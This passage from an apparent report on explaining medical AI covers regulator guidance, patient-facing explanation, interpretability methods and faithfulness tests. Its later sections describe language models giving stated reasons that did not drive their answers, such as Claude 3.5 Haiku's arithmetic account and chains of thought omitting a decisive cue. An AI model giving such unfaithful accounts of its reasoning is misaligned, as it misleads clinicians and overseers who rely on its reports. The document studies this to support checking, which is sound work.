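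Managers and insurers usually need reasons they can defend to other people. A hospital manager may have to explain why the doctor on call left another ward to answer this alert. A health insurer may want to see how the case meets the terms of a policy. McDermid and colleagues note that insurers covering the supplier's liability may ask for evidence that it met the regulator's requirements, and may set stricter ones. Feature attributions provide very little of this information. They can show that the woman's breathing rate raised her score, but not why the hospital chose to call a doctor at a score of, say, 30% rather than 40%. The people who chose that threshold have to explain why they chose it.

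### The AI Airlock workshop

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, works through difficult cases with manufacturers in a programme called the AI Airlock. On 18 March 2025 it held an online workshop on what different groups need from an explanation. The resulting report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (October 2025), summarises the discussion and is not formal MHRA policy.

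Participants agreed that different groups need different explanations. Developers, who may not fully understand their own system, need to know how it works and how to fix it. Regulators need proof of safety and quality, and an account of how the model behaves across all its predictions helps provide it. Clinicians need to know why the system made this suggestion for this patient, and whether it fits accepted practice. Participants thought that most patients do not want technical detail but do want a meaningful account of how a decision about their health came about. The MHRA lists people from industry, clinical practice, regulation, academia and technology among those who attended, but not patients, so this last finding is mostly other people's opinion of what patients want.

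Workshop participants also warned that too much detail can overload readers and reduce their confidence, while too little can lead them to trust the system blindly or misread its output. One suggested remedy was a summary that lets readers "drill down" for more. Some participants argued that a little knowledge can make users overconfident, and that designers should assume minimal expertise. These points are reasonable, but they came from a discussion rather than an experiment.

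Drawing on BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to managing the risks of medical devices that use machine learning, the MHRA report defines an AI system as explainable if it presents "the important factors that influence a decision" in a way people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include how much weight each factor has. This is stricter than interpretability of advice, because the factors must have influenced the decision.

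The guide, BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), is advice, not a specification. A footnote in it uses the terms in yet another way, linking "explainability" with technical details that interest data scientists and "interpretability" with how predictable a system is, which may matter more to its users. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) found that such standards do not set out what each group of users should receive, and suggested that the agency could publish expectations with examples.

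Much of the workshop concerned OncoFlow, a product that suggests treatments to the teams of specialists who meet to discuss cancer patients. One part extracts facts from scan and pathology reports, and another matches them to treatment guidelines. Participants considered three forms of explanation for it:

- An *explainability statement* is a written description of how the system works in general, simple for patients and more detailed for regulators and technical staff. Participants wanted a standard template.
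- *Model reasoning* lays out the steps from the patient's reports to the recommendation, like a flowchart, so that a clinician can look for a wrong turn.
- *Quantitative approaches* are charts of which findings or words had the most influence. They use SHAP or a similar method called LIME, which fits a simple model to small variations on one case.

A general statement cannot explain why a particular woman received her recommendation. Written reasoning can, but the steps shown may not be the ones that determined the recommendation, as with any chain of thought. Charts of influence may not match the way clinicians reason, and participants pointed out that SHAP and LIME need explaining too. Participants also wanted the reasoning to make clear which sources of data were missing. Health records often omit a patient's preferences and home life, for example, which a cancer team needs to consider.

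OncoFlow's developers also surveyed 16 clinicians. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and the logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. All 16 wanted text and visuals together. These answers are hard to reconcile with the warning about overload, although survey respondents have more time to read than clinicians on a night shift. The clinicians also expected more detail in high-risk or acute cases, when there is often the least time to read it.

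### Six kinds of explanation for a cancer patient

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a broader view of what an explanation should contain. Its guidance, produced with the Alan Turing Institute, covers every sector. The ICO's *Explaining AI in practice* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. *What goes into an explanation?* identifies six types of explanation, and *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* applies them to a system that looks for tumours on scans.

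| Type | What it explains | What the cancer patient might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system gave this result | Which area of the scan it flagged, and how the doctors used that in their diagnosis |
| Impact | What effects the result may have | What the diagnosis could mean for her, and what happens next |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable, and who can review the decision | Whom to ask if she doubts the diagnosis |
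| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | How often it is right, and whether it worked as intended in her case |
| Data | What information the system used | Which of her scans it used, and what sort of scans its developers trained it on |
| Fairness | How the organisation guards against bias | Whether the training scans included enough patients like her |

Every type of explanation can cover the process or the outcome. An explanation of fairness, for example, can cover what the hospital and its supplier did to prevent bias, which is the process, or whether this patient was treated equitably, which is the outcome.

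In the ICO's example, the hospital puts the first four types in a top layer, which a clinician explains face to face and backs up on paper or by email. Data and fairness go in a second layer, which patients get on paper, by email or in an app. That order will suit many patients, but someone from a group that medical research has often neglected might want to hear about fairness first, and would have to know that the second layer existed.

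The saliency map in this example could also mislead a patient about the size of the tumour. The radiologist receives the map, and the doctors may show it to the patient because a highlighted area is easy to grasp. The ICO calls this area "the cancerous region", but the pixels that influenced the prediction may cover more or less than the tumour. The doctor would need to explain what the colours mean.

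### The questions patients ask

Only one of the ICO's six types of explanation is about the model's reasons. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, give a reason why the others matter. People ask for an explanation when something puzzles them, and an answer that leaves them puzzled has failed, even if it is true. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Passmore, an adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from being told "All men are mortal."

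A patient asks why her ultrasound scan used a contrast agent, and the clinician explains how the agent reflects sound and makes blood flow visible. The patient may instead have wanted to know whether the doctors suspected cancer, or what the side effects were.

Ploug and Holm expect patients to be puzzled by a diagnosis involving AI for three common reasons. A patient facing a major decision may want to know how certain the diagnosis is, which requires explaining how accurate the AI is and why the clinician relied on it. A patient who is surprised by the diagnosis, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms has a different one, needs a contrastive explanation. This shows why the evidence points to this condition and not the one she expected. A suspicious patient may ask who built the system, who profits from it or whether it is racially biased. Ploug and Holm argue that she may want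 a way to contest the result, possibly with a second opinion, more than an explanation.

They conclude that current methods often answer the wrong question, but they overstate part of their case. They say these methods mainly describe which features a model uses in general, rather than why one patient got a particular result. But SHAP and LIME can both explain individual predictions, and McDermid and colleagues found that methods for single predictions are far more common than methods for whole models. Counterfactuals can also answer some contrastive questions. An LLM will answer nearly any question of the form "Why not something else?", but a fluent answer isn't evidence that it considered the alternative.

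The rest of the argument holds up well. A patient can't learn from an attribution why her doctor agreed with the software or who paid for it. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, reports that patients said three things would help them trust that AI is safe, none of them about the model's inputs: knowing when clinicians use it, that it supports clinicians and does not replace them, and that there is clear accountability.

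### Tailoring one explanation step by step

The woman on the surgical ward illustrates how the tailoring might work. Suppose a SHAP calculation for the original ward model, which uses many entries from her record, attributes 14 percentage points to her breathing rate, 9 to the 3 a.m. time stamp on her blood test and 1 to everything else. Added to the ward's usual 10%, these give a prediction of 34%. Suppose also that the model doesn't use written notes, so it has no information about pain.

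Somebody first has to choose which reasons to include. The breathing rate is an easy choice, because it had the most influence and anyone can check it. The time stamp is also worth including, although it sounds silly, because it accounts for 9 of the 24 points and probably reflects the staff's own worry. A doctor who did not know about it might take the whole 34% as independent confirmation of that worry. A sensible rule is to leave out a reason only if knowing it would not change what the reader does. Her falling blood pressure did not influence the estimate, so it can appear as an observation but not as a reason.

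The next choice is which comparison to make. McDermid and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer contrastive explanations. SHAP already compares the patient with a baseline, typically an average patient, but the reader may have a different comparison in mind. The nurse may wonder why the alert came at 4 a.m. and not at midnight, and the answer is that the breathing rate and the blood test are new. The patient may compare tonight with yesterday, when she felt fine. The doctor may ask, "Why a clot and not an infection?" The model provides no basis for an answer, because it estimates the need for intensive care and does not diagnose. The software should display this limitation plainly. If an LLM writes the explanation, it may well generate an answer anyway, from general medical knowledge.

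The obvious way to handle the level of detail is to give a short summary with more detail underneath. Twenty developers of tools that use sensors to help assess mental and neurological conditions recommended a similar design in *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). Many readers will never open the details, so anything that could change the decision belongs in the summary. For the doctor, that includes the caveat about the blood test, but not the full list of contributions.

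At least one developer in Guhan and colleagues' study warned that too much customisation could introduce bias and make a system less reliable. If a surgeon could hide every reason she found unconvincing, the software would soon show her only what she already believed.

The explanation also has to convey two kinds of uncertainty, which readers can easily confuse. The 34% expresses uncertainty about what will happen to the woman. The second kind is about whether 34% is the right figure, which depends on how well the model has performed on similar patients. "The system is 34% confident" confuses the two. Of the 16 clinicians in the OncoFlow survey, nine wanted a detailed explanation of uncertainty, seven wanted a flag on uncertain outputs, and none wanted uncertainty left out. The explanation also needs to state what information the model lacks. "The model has no information about pain" takes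 a few seconds to read and gives the doctor something to ask about.

### Reading level, translation and health literacy

The Flesch–Kincaid formula gives a rough reading level for English text, as a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"Your elevated breathing rate indicates an increased probability of deterioration" has 10 words and 26 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.9 + 30.68 − 15.59, or about 19, which is postgraduate level. "You are breathing faster than before, so you may be getting worse" has 12 words and 16 syllables. Its grade is 4.68 + 15.73 − 15.59, or about 4.8, suitable for a child of about ten.

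The second sentence is better for almost any patient, and probably for a tired doctor too. But the formula only counts words, sentences and syllables. If "faster" becomes "slower", the sentence is false but the grade is still 4.8. The formula also rates "shock" as an easy word, although in medicine it means a dangerous failure of the circulation rather than a nasty surprise. It rates "antibiotics" as hard because the word has five syllables, although most patients know it. A writer can also lower the grade by splitting a sentence at the word "because", which may remove the link between the reason and the advice.

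The formula's constants are set for English, so the grade of an English original is a poor guide to how hard a translation will be to read. Translation can also introduce errors. *Once* means "eleven" in Spanish, so an English "once a day" left untranslated in a Spanish leaflet could be dangerous. Qualifying words are easy to lose, and "may be getting worse" can become "is getting worse". One precaution is to have a second translator put the text back into English without seeing the original, and then to check that the numbers, negatives and words such as "may" match in the two English versions.

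The developers in Guhan and colleagues' study thought patients should receive results that match their literacy and do not cause needless anxiety. One added that data about a patient's disease should not send the patient "down a rabbit hole of Googling". These are opinions, and the study did not test any wording on patients. At the bedside, however, a nurse can check whether patients understand the advice by asking them to explain it in their own words, which also works for those who cannot read the text.

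### Four versions of the same alert

The versions below use the invented case, with a few more invented details. The doctor needs something to act on:

> Her estimated risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours is 34%, compared with the usual 10% for this ward. Her breathing rate has risen from 16 to 26 since midnight, which added 14 points. Staff took blood at 3 a.m., which added 9. The model uses the time of the test, not the result, so part of this estimate may reflect staff concern. Her blood pressure has fallen slightly, but this did not affect the estimate. The model has no information about pain. Urgent review is advised.

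A nurse could tell the patient:

> You are breathing faster than you were at midnight. We use a computer program to help us spot patients who may be getting worse, and it suggests a doctor should see you now. It also took into account that we did a blood test in the night, which we often do when we are worried about someone. Most people with a score like yours do not need intensive care, but about 34 in 100 do, compared with 10 in 100 on this ward as a whole. The doctor will examine you and talk to you about what to do next. Do you have any pain?

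The nurse might reasonably ask whether the patient wants the numbers before giving them. The regulator's version is mainly about other patients:

> The model estimates the risk that an adult on a surgical ward will need intensive care within 24 hours. Its advice goes to a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. Across all patients, breathing rate and the timing of blood tests affect the estimate most. Of 1,000 test patients with estimates close to 34%, 338 needed intensive care within a day. The timing of blood tests reflects staff behaviour, so the model may overestimate risk in hospitals that take routine blood samples at night. The model does not use written notes. In the example case, the timing of blood tests contributed 9 points of the 24-point rise in estimated risk.

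The developer's version is closest to the raw calculation:

> The model's output is 0.34, against a baseline of 0.10. In SHAP values on the probability scale, with surgical ward patients as the comparison group, breathing rate adds 0.14, the time of the blood test adds 0.09, and all other inputs together add 0.01. The test time is probably a proxy for staff concern. You could check this by rerunning this case with the test at 8 a.m., retraining the model without the test time field, and comparing results from hospitals that do routine night-time tests. The model does not use free-text notes.

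### When simplification changes the meaning

The doctor's version includes the statement that the woman's blood pressure "did not affect the estimate". An LLM or a hurried nurse might simplify this for the patient as "Your blood pressure is fine." That turns a statement about the model into one about the woman's health, which is wrong because her blood pressure has fallen.

The same slip can happen in stages. "Her breathing rate added 14 points to the estimate" becomes "Her fast breathing puts her at risk", and then "She will be safer if her breathing slows down." Each rewording seems slightly clearer. But strong opioid painkillers slow breathing, so a large dose might well lower her estimated risk while putting her in more danger.

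Accurate figures can still mislead. "You will probably not need intensive care" and "Your risk is more than three times the usual" are both true of this patient, but either one alone would give her the wrong impression. Her version therefore gives both her own risk, 34 in 100, and the usual risk, 10 in 100.

Ploug and Holm point out that the explanations patients receive have often been simplified twice. A method such as LIME simplifies the model, and then the clinician simplifies the method's output. Any error in the first simplification carries over into the second. Writers can avoid adding further rounds of simplification by producing every version from one master record rather than from another version. For this alert, the record would list the estimate and its baseline, the contributions, the observations that had no influence, the missing information and the recommended action.

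The record also lets a reviewer check the versions against each other. For each version, the reviewer marks every item in the record as present, absent or contradicted. A contradiction is always an error, but a version can leave out an item that would not change what its reader does. The patient's version can therefore omit SHAP values, but the doctor's must include the caveat about the blood test. The reviewer then looks for claims that appear in a version but not in the record, such as "Your blood pressure is fine." Software like He and Martens' can do part of this checking by comparing values, directions and rankings with the table of attributions. It would probably miss the sentence about blood pressure, which contains no figure and does not mention the model, so a clinician still has to read the patient's version before anyone uses it.

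## How this differs from methods that open the model

The four versions of the ward alert all use the same SHAP values, and none of them describes how the model got from the record to the 34%. Technical interpretability studies those intermediate steps. Its results are usually numbers and diagrams for specialists, so the nurse could do little with them at 4 a.m., but they can help show whether the reason on the screen matches what the model computed.

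Methods that open the model study its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes an input. A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns one list into another. An LLM produces a list, often thousands of numbers long, for every token at every layer. Anyone who has the model's files can record these lists, but a hospital that uses a commercial chatbot through a website generally can't. The numbers have no labels, so most of the work is finding out what they stand for.

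### Reading one concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a single fact from the model's activations. Researchers run labelled cases through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then typically fit a logistic regression with those activations as its inputs, using the same kind of formula as the simple risk model described earlier. Fitting changes only the regression's weights and constant, not the model. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

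Labelling the examples is often the most laborious part of training a probe. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, got their labels with little extra work by using the diagnosis codes that hospital coders assign to discharge summaries. They sorted 8,617 summaries into 17 broad groups, such as circulatory and respiratory disease, and ran them through 11 freely downloadable LLMs. They scored the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random summary from the right group above a random summary from elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. In ten of the 11 models, the probes averaged between 0.90 and 0.93.

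So the activations clearly distinguish a heart patient's summary from a lung patient's. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. In the ward case, a probe might well recover the woman's blood pressure from the risk model's activations, even though her blood pressure did not affect the estimate. A developer should therefore not take the probe's success as evidence that the model used the information.

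### Splitting activity into features with names

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are more exploratory. They address a problem that researchers call superposition: networks appear to pack more concepts into a layer than it has numbers, so each number takes part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the list **x** into a much longer list **z**, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from it:

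**z** = ReLU(*W*₁(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

**x̂** = *W*₂**z** + **b**

Loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the loss small. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries of **z** at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of **z** is a "feature". Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so a person or another model has to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

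In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) did this for MedCLIP, a model that turns each chest X-ray into 512 numbers. Their autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which about 16 were active on a typical image. They showed the X-rays that most strongly activated a feature to MedGemma, a medical model that reads images, and asked it to name what they had in common. Then they gave MedGemma that name with a new mix of images and asked which ones matched. Twenty-one distinct names passed 70% accuracy, compared with only two for MedCLIP's original numbers. Guessing would give 50%.

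The autoencoder had 16 times as many candidate features, so comparing 21 with two overstates its advantage, although a larger share of its features also scored well. The names are less distinct than the count suggests. One feature is "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart) and another is "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". MedGemma both wrote the names and took the test, so the test was not an independent check. Renzulli and colleagues say medical experts still need to check the results.

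Vaidyanathan and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to their discharge summaries. The best single feature for a disease group reached an AUC of 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models, not far below a full probe. The features responded more to the patient's story than to the name of the disease. In the Qwen models, on average fewer than three of the ten best features for each group became active when the text was only a label such as "acute myocardial infarction".

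To find out whether the models use this information, the team combined the features for each disease group into one direction, which they call a clinical concept centre. They asked each model to choose the right disease group for a summary, and added the matching direction to its activations. In one Qwen model, the probability of the correct answer rose by 6.9 percentage points from 37.6%. About 4.4 points remained after they subtracted the effect of random directions of the same size. The paper concludes that all 11 models use the concept centres. That seems fair for the Qwen models, but the rise was at most two points in the six Gemma models, and the confidence interval includes zero for two of them.

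A probe could read the disease group almost equally well at every depth of the network, but in the Qwen models adding the direction had its largest effect roughly 60–85% of the way through. In one model, the effect there was more than ten times as large as at other depths where a probe could read the group just as well.

*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) describes a more practical use, in software that searches for medical passages to give an LLM. An autoencoder turns each question and passage into 3,072 features, with at most 64 active, and the system ranks passages by the cosine similarity of these features. The similarity is a sum with one term per feature, so a reader can see which features put a passage ahead.

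One example question was what laboratory monitoring newborns need when they take oral retinoids. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. The features "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" added about 0.06, 0.15 and 0.05 to the acne passage's score. "Infant health" added nothing, because that passage never mentions infants. The passage with the answer lists the blood tests and their timing but doesn't use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", so it scored lower on two of those features. A developer could act on that finding, and a doctor could understand it without knowing any mathematics.

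Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage, and predicted whether the feature would be active in that passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of the 30, but Bouchacourt and Brison drew these features from the 60 with the best scores. When an LLM made the same kind of prediction across a wider range of features, its predictions had a correlation with the features' actual activity of 0.44 on the collection used for training and 0.23–0.33 on five others.

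### Tracing a diagnosis that nobody mentioned

An attribution graph goes further by linking features into a route from the prompt to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers first trained a replacement model, with 30 million features, to imitate much of the original's processing. For a given prompt, software calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the next word. The researchers then discarded the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing a group of features in the original and observing what changed.

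One of their prompts describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it answers "visual disturbances", with protein in the urine as its second choice. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that doesn't appear by name in the prompt.

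In the graph, the links from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances" pass through features for preeclampsia. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that the links should run directly if the model were repeating medical text by surface association. The features for pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by those for blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, as a rival explanation of the pain.

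Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. Activity in the features for its symptoms dropped sharply, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the unstated diagnosis influenced the model's question.

After answering, the model wrote a rationale stating that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. The rationale agrees with the graph on the main point, but it would be faithful only in part, since the graph also shows a rival diagnosis and how much the pregnancy counted.

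The paper also describes, more briefly, a less reassuring case. A 45-year-old man has had a month of tiredness and breathlessness, and his ankles swell by evening. The model suggests asking about chest pain and gives an orderly list of reasons, including how urgent a heart attack would be. In the graph, the swelling and breathlessness link clearly to features for heart failure, but features for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies) receive only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced the answer, and a doctor who read only the list of reasons would not see this uncertainty.

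### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest mismatch between a model's stated reason and its internals comes from arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which works out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

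When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same two routes as before, with no carrying. The explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but it is faithful only in that the model did use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit.

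Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason why the model's explanation didn't match its calculation. The model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to calculate them without such help. Medical textbooks also contain many tidy justifications, so a model could presumably reach a diagnosis one way and justify it another. The arithmetic case doesn't show how often that happens, and it concerns a justification given after the answer rather than a chain of thought written before it.

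### How far to trust the diagrams

These cases are also ones where the method succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The method doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which move information between words. Where the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that the work took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas a hospital record can run to thousands.

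The names of features can also be disputed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, treats a name as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. The same description may fit unrelated features. A concept may be spread over several features, so an inactive feature does not prove that the concept is absent. In several settings, standard interpretability scores were similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

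Interventions can mislead too. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, editing a model's activations changed its answer through a route that had been inactive until the edit. Suppressing a feature that the model does use may also change nothing if another route takes over, so the feature wrongly appears unused. The preeclampsia result is more convincing than most because the graph had shown gallbladder disease as the alternative before the researchers suppressed anything.

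### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

If internal methods are slow and partial, it is tempting to rely on the model's own written reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this is not enough unless somebody checks it. They set out four conditions that a chain of thought should meet to be faithful. The earlier example of the consultant's note, in which "?PE" alone was enough to make an LLM answer "pulmonary embolism", illustrates all four:

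- *Causal relevance:* changing a step should change the answer. If the LLM still answers "pulmonary embolism" after someone alters "her breathing is fast" to "her breathing is normal", that step did no work.
- *Causal dependence:* the answer has to come from the written reasoning. Here it came from the consultant's note.
- *Completeness:* the chain has to disclose every critical cause, and this one omits "?PE".
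- *Soundness:* the reasoning should meet ordinary standards, such as logic. This chain may well pass, because fast breathing soon after surgery is a good reason to suspect a clot.

Barez and colleagues call the conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. It makes more sense not to require soundness, since an accurate report of bad reasoning would be very useful to a doctor, who could then ignore the advice.

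They attribute unfaithful chains of thought partly to structure. An LLM processes many things at once, along routes that may overlap or duplicate each other, but a chain of thought is a single line of text and can follow at most one of those routes, as in the account of 36 + 59.

They also measured how often researchers treat a chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. An LLM classified 1,000 papers about chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, by how much their claims relied on this assumption. In 217 papers, the method or a safety argument depended on it. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, or 40%. With so few medical papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to more than half. The claims in those 14 papers would fail if the chains were unfaithful, but the count doesn't show that they were.

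One reply is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning every influence on the answer. Many of the findings that chains of thought are unfaithful come from experiments that put a hint in the prompt and count how often the chain mentions that the model used it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A chain that omits a minor influence may still correctly describe how the woman's fast breathing led to the diagnosis.

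Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a faithful chain need not put every internal computation into words, and class chains that omit a shortcut as "lossy, not false", and useful once somebody has validated them. The remaining dispute is over which omissions matter. Leaving out "?PE" matters a great deal to a doctor, because the LLM's answer then looks like an independent second opinion.

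Other researchers point out that on hard problems a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps, which makes the text part of the computation rather than a commentary on it. Barez and colleagues agree that this can happen and conclude that faithfulness needs testing task by task. A chain of thought about a difficult combination of drugs might therefore deserve more trust than one about a textbook case, where the model could have answered immediately, but medical studies would have to confirm this.

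Doctors rationalise too, so critics ask why a model should meet a higher standard. Barez and colleagues give three reasons: other evidence, such as official documents, can be used to cross-examine people; people do not normally train to hide their real thoughts; and researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's mind. The third reason is weaker in practice, because inspecting a model helps a hospital only if someone can interpret what is there, which currently takes specialists, time and access to the model's files.

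### Attributions and models simple enough to read

Feature attributions and saliency maps fall between a written reason and a study of the model's internals. They depend on how the model behaves, so they contain more information about it than a doctor's textbook rationale would. But they show only which inputs mattered, not what the model recognised in a highlighted region or how it combined its inputs, as with the two small lactate models.

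Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, make a similar criticism of attribution methods for intensive care models. These methods score each measurement at each moment separately, while clinicians think in terms of episodes, such as a patient going into shock overnight. Their autoencoder learned 1,280 features from a model's activations, each with its own time windows and its own small group of measurements. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 feature labels, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. On four of the five model designs tested, removing the data this method selected changed the predictions more than removing the data attribution methods selected.

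The features still had to be put into words, so Yeo and colleagues had an LLM write explanations from either the features or the attributions. In a comparison with one common attribution method, another LLM rated the feature-based explanations better for their reasoning about clinical concepts in 33 cases and worse in 15, with two ties. Clinicians leaned the same way, but judged the two kinds about equally faithful. Without the feature labels, the feature-based explanations no longer had a clear advantage. Yeo and colleagues also warn that the LLM has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from almost any source. Explaining a finding from inside the model to a nurse therefore raises the same difficulty as explaining a SHAP table.

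Another option is to avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Suppose the ward used an invented points score: 3 points for a breathing rate above 24, 2 for low blood pressure and 1 for age over 70, with a call to the doctor at 4 points. The woman is 71 and takes 26 breaths a minute, so she scores 4. "Her breathing rate is above 24 and she is over 70" is the full reason for the call, and the nurse can check it by hand. If the score also gave points for having a blood test at 3 a.m., someone would probably notice and question that rule before the hospital adopted the score.

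Even here, the nurse can't learn from the score why age should count, just as MYCIN's users couldn't learn why its rules were true. Such models also quickly stop being simple, as with the 301 rules for predicting arm lymphedema. For LLMs, this option is mostly still at the research stage. Barez and colleagues describe models in which most connections are zero, so that researchers can find the relevant circuits more easily. Such a model would have to be much larger to match an ordinary LLM, which they consider impractical at present.

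A hospital that can't get a readable model for the job may want to give stated reasons to the people who act on the advice, and also have the developer or an outside specialist check the system by studying its internals.

| | Interpretability of advice | Technical interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What are the reasons for this advice, in words the reader can understand? | What did the model compute on the way to its output? |
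| Audience | Clinicians, patients, carers, managers, insurers and regulators | Researchers, developers and specialist auditors |
| Access needed | The model's output, and for attributions the ability to run it on altered inputs | The model's weights and activations |
| Cost | Usually seconds per case, plus the time to check the wording | Training the tools, then up to several hours of expert work on one short prompt |
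| Typical failure | A convincing reason that did not drive the advice | A partial or mislabelled picture that a clinician can't use without help |

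## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the advice

A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot can't draw an attribution graph of it, but can test it by changing the input. If the chatbot cites a finding in the notes as its reason for a diagnosis, staff can delete the finding, ask again and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that researchers test inputs and outputs because they have no list of an LLM's true reasons to compare with the stated ones. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) checked whether an LLM's explanation was consistent with its later behaviour. They found that consistency depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, so a good result for one kind of advice may not hold for another.

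### Deleting a cited reason

Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and then an answer, and to copy out the exact words in the question that each step relied on. Software then replaced these quotations in the question with "REDACTED", one at a time, and asked the question again after each change. A step counted as causal if the answer changed.

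On average, deleting a step's quotation changed the answer for 10% of steps with GPT-5, 12% with Claude and 11% with Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues read this as a sign that the models often justify answers after the fact.

The paper's own figures indicate that deletions harmed answers more often than they improved them, although it claims the opposite. When GPT-5 had answered correctly, 5% of deletions made it wrong. When it had answered wrongly, 31% of deletions made it right. But it had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 wrongly, so deletions did about 4.6 questions' worth of harm (92 × 0.05) and 2.5 of improvement (8 × 0.31). The same calculation gives a net loss for Claude and Gemini, and average accuracy fell by 2 points for GPT-5, 8 for Claude and 5 for Gemini.

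*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* applied a similar test to six other models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the main clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of concepts whose removal changed the answer:

CFS(*q*, *m*) = |{*c* ∈ *C* : *A*(*q* \ *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)}| / |*C*|

Here *C* is the set of concepts that model *m* cited for question *q*, *A*(*q*) is the model's original answer, and *A*(*q* \ *c*) is its answer once concept *c* is removed.

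The paper works through a question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol problems. Asked what doctors were most likely to find next, GPT-4o mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition.

| Concept cited | Answer after its removal | Counted as necessary? |
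|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Same | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Different | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Same | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Different | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. The average across all six models and 150 questions was 0.233, which the paper reports as 23.3% of cited concepts being causally necessary.

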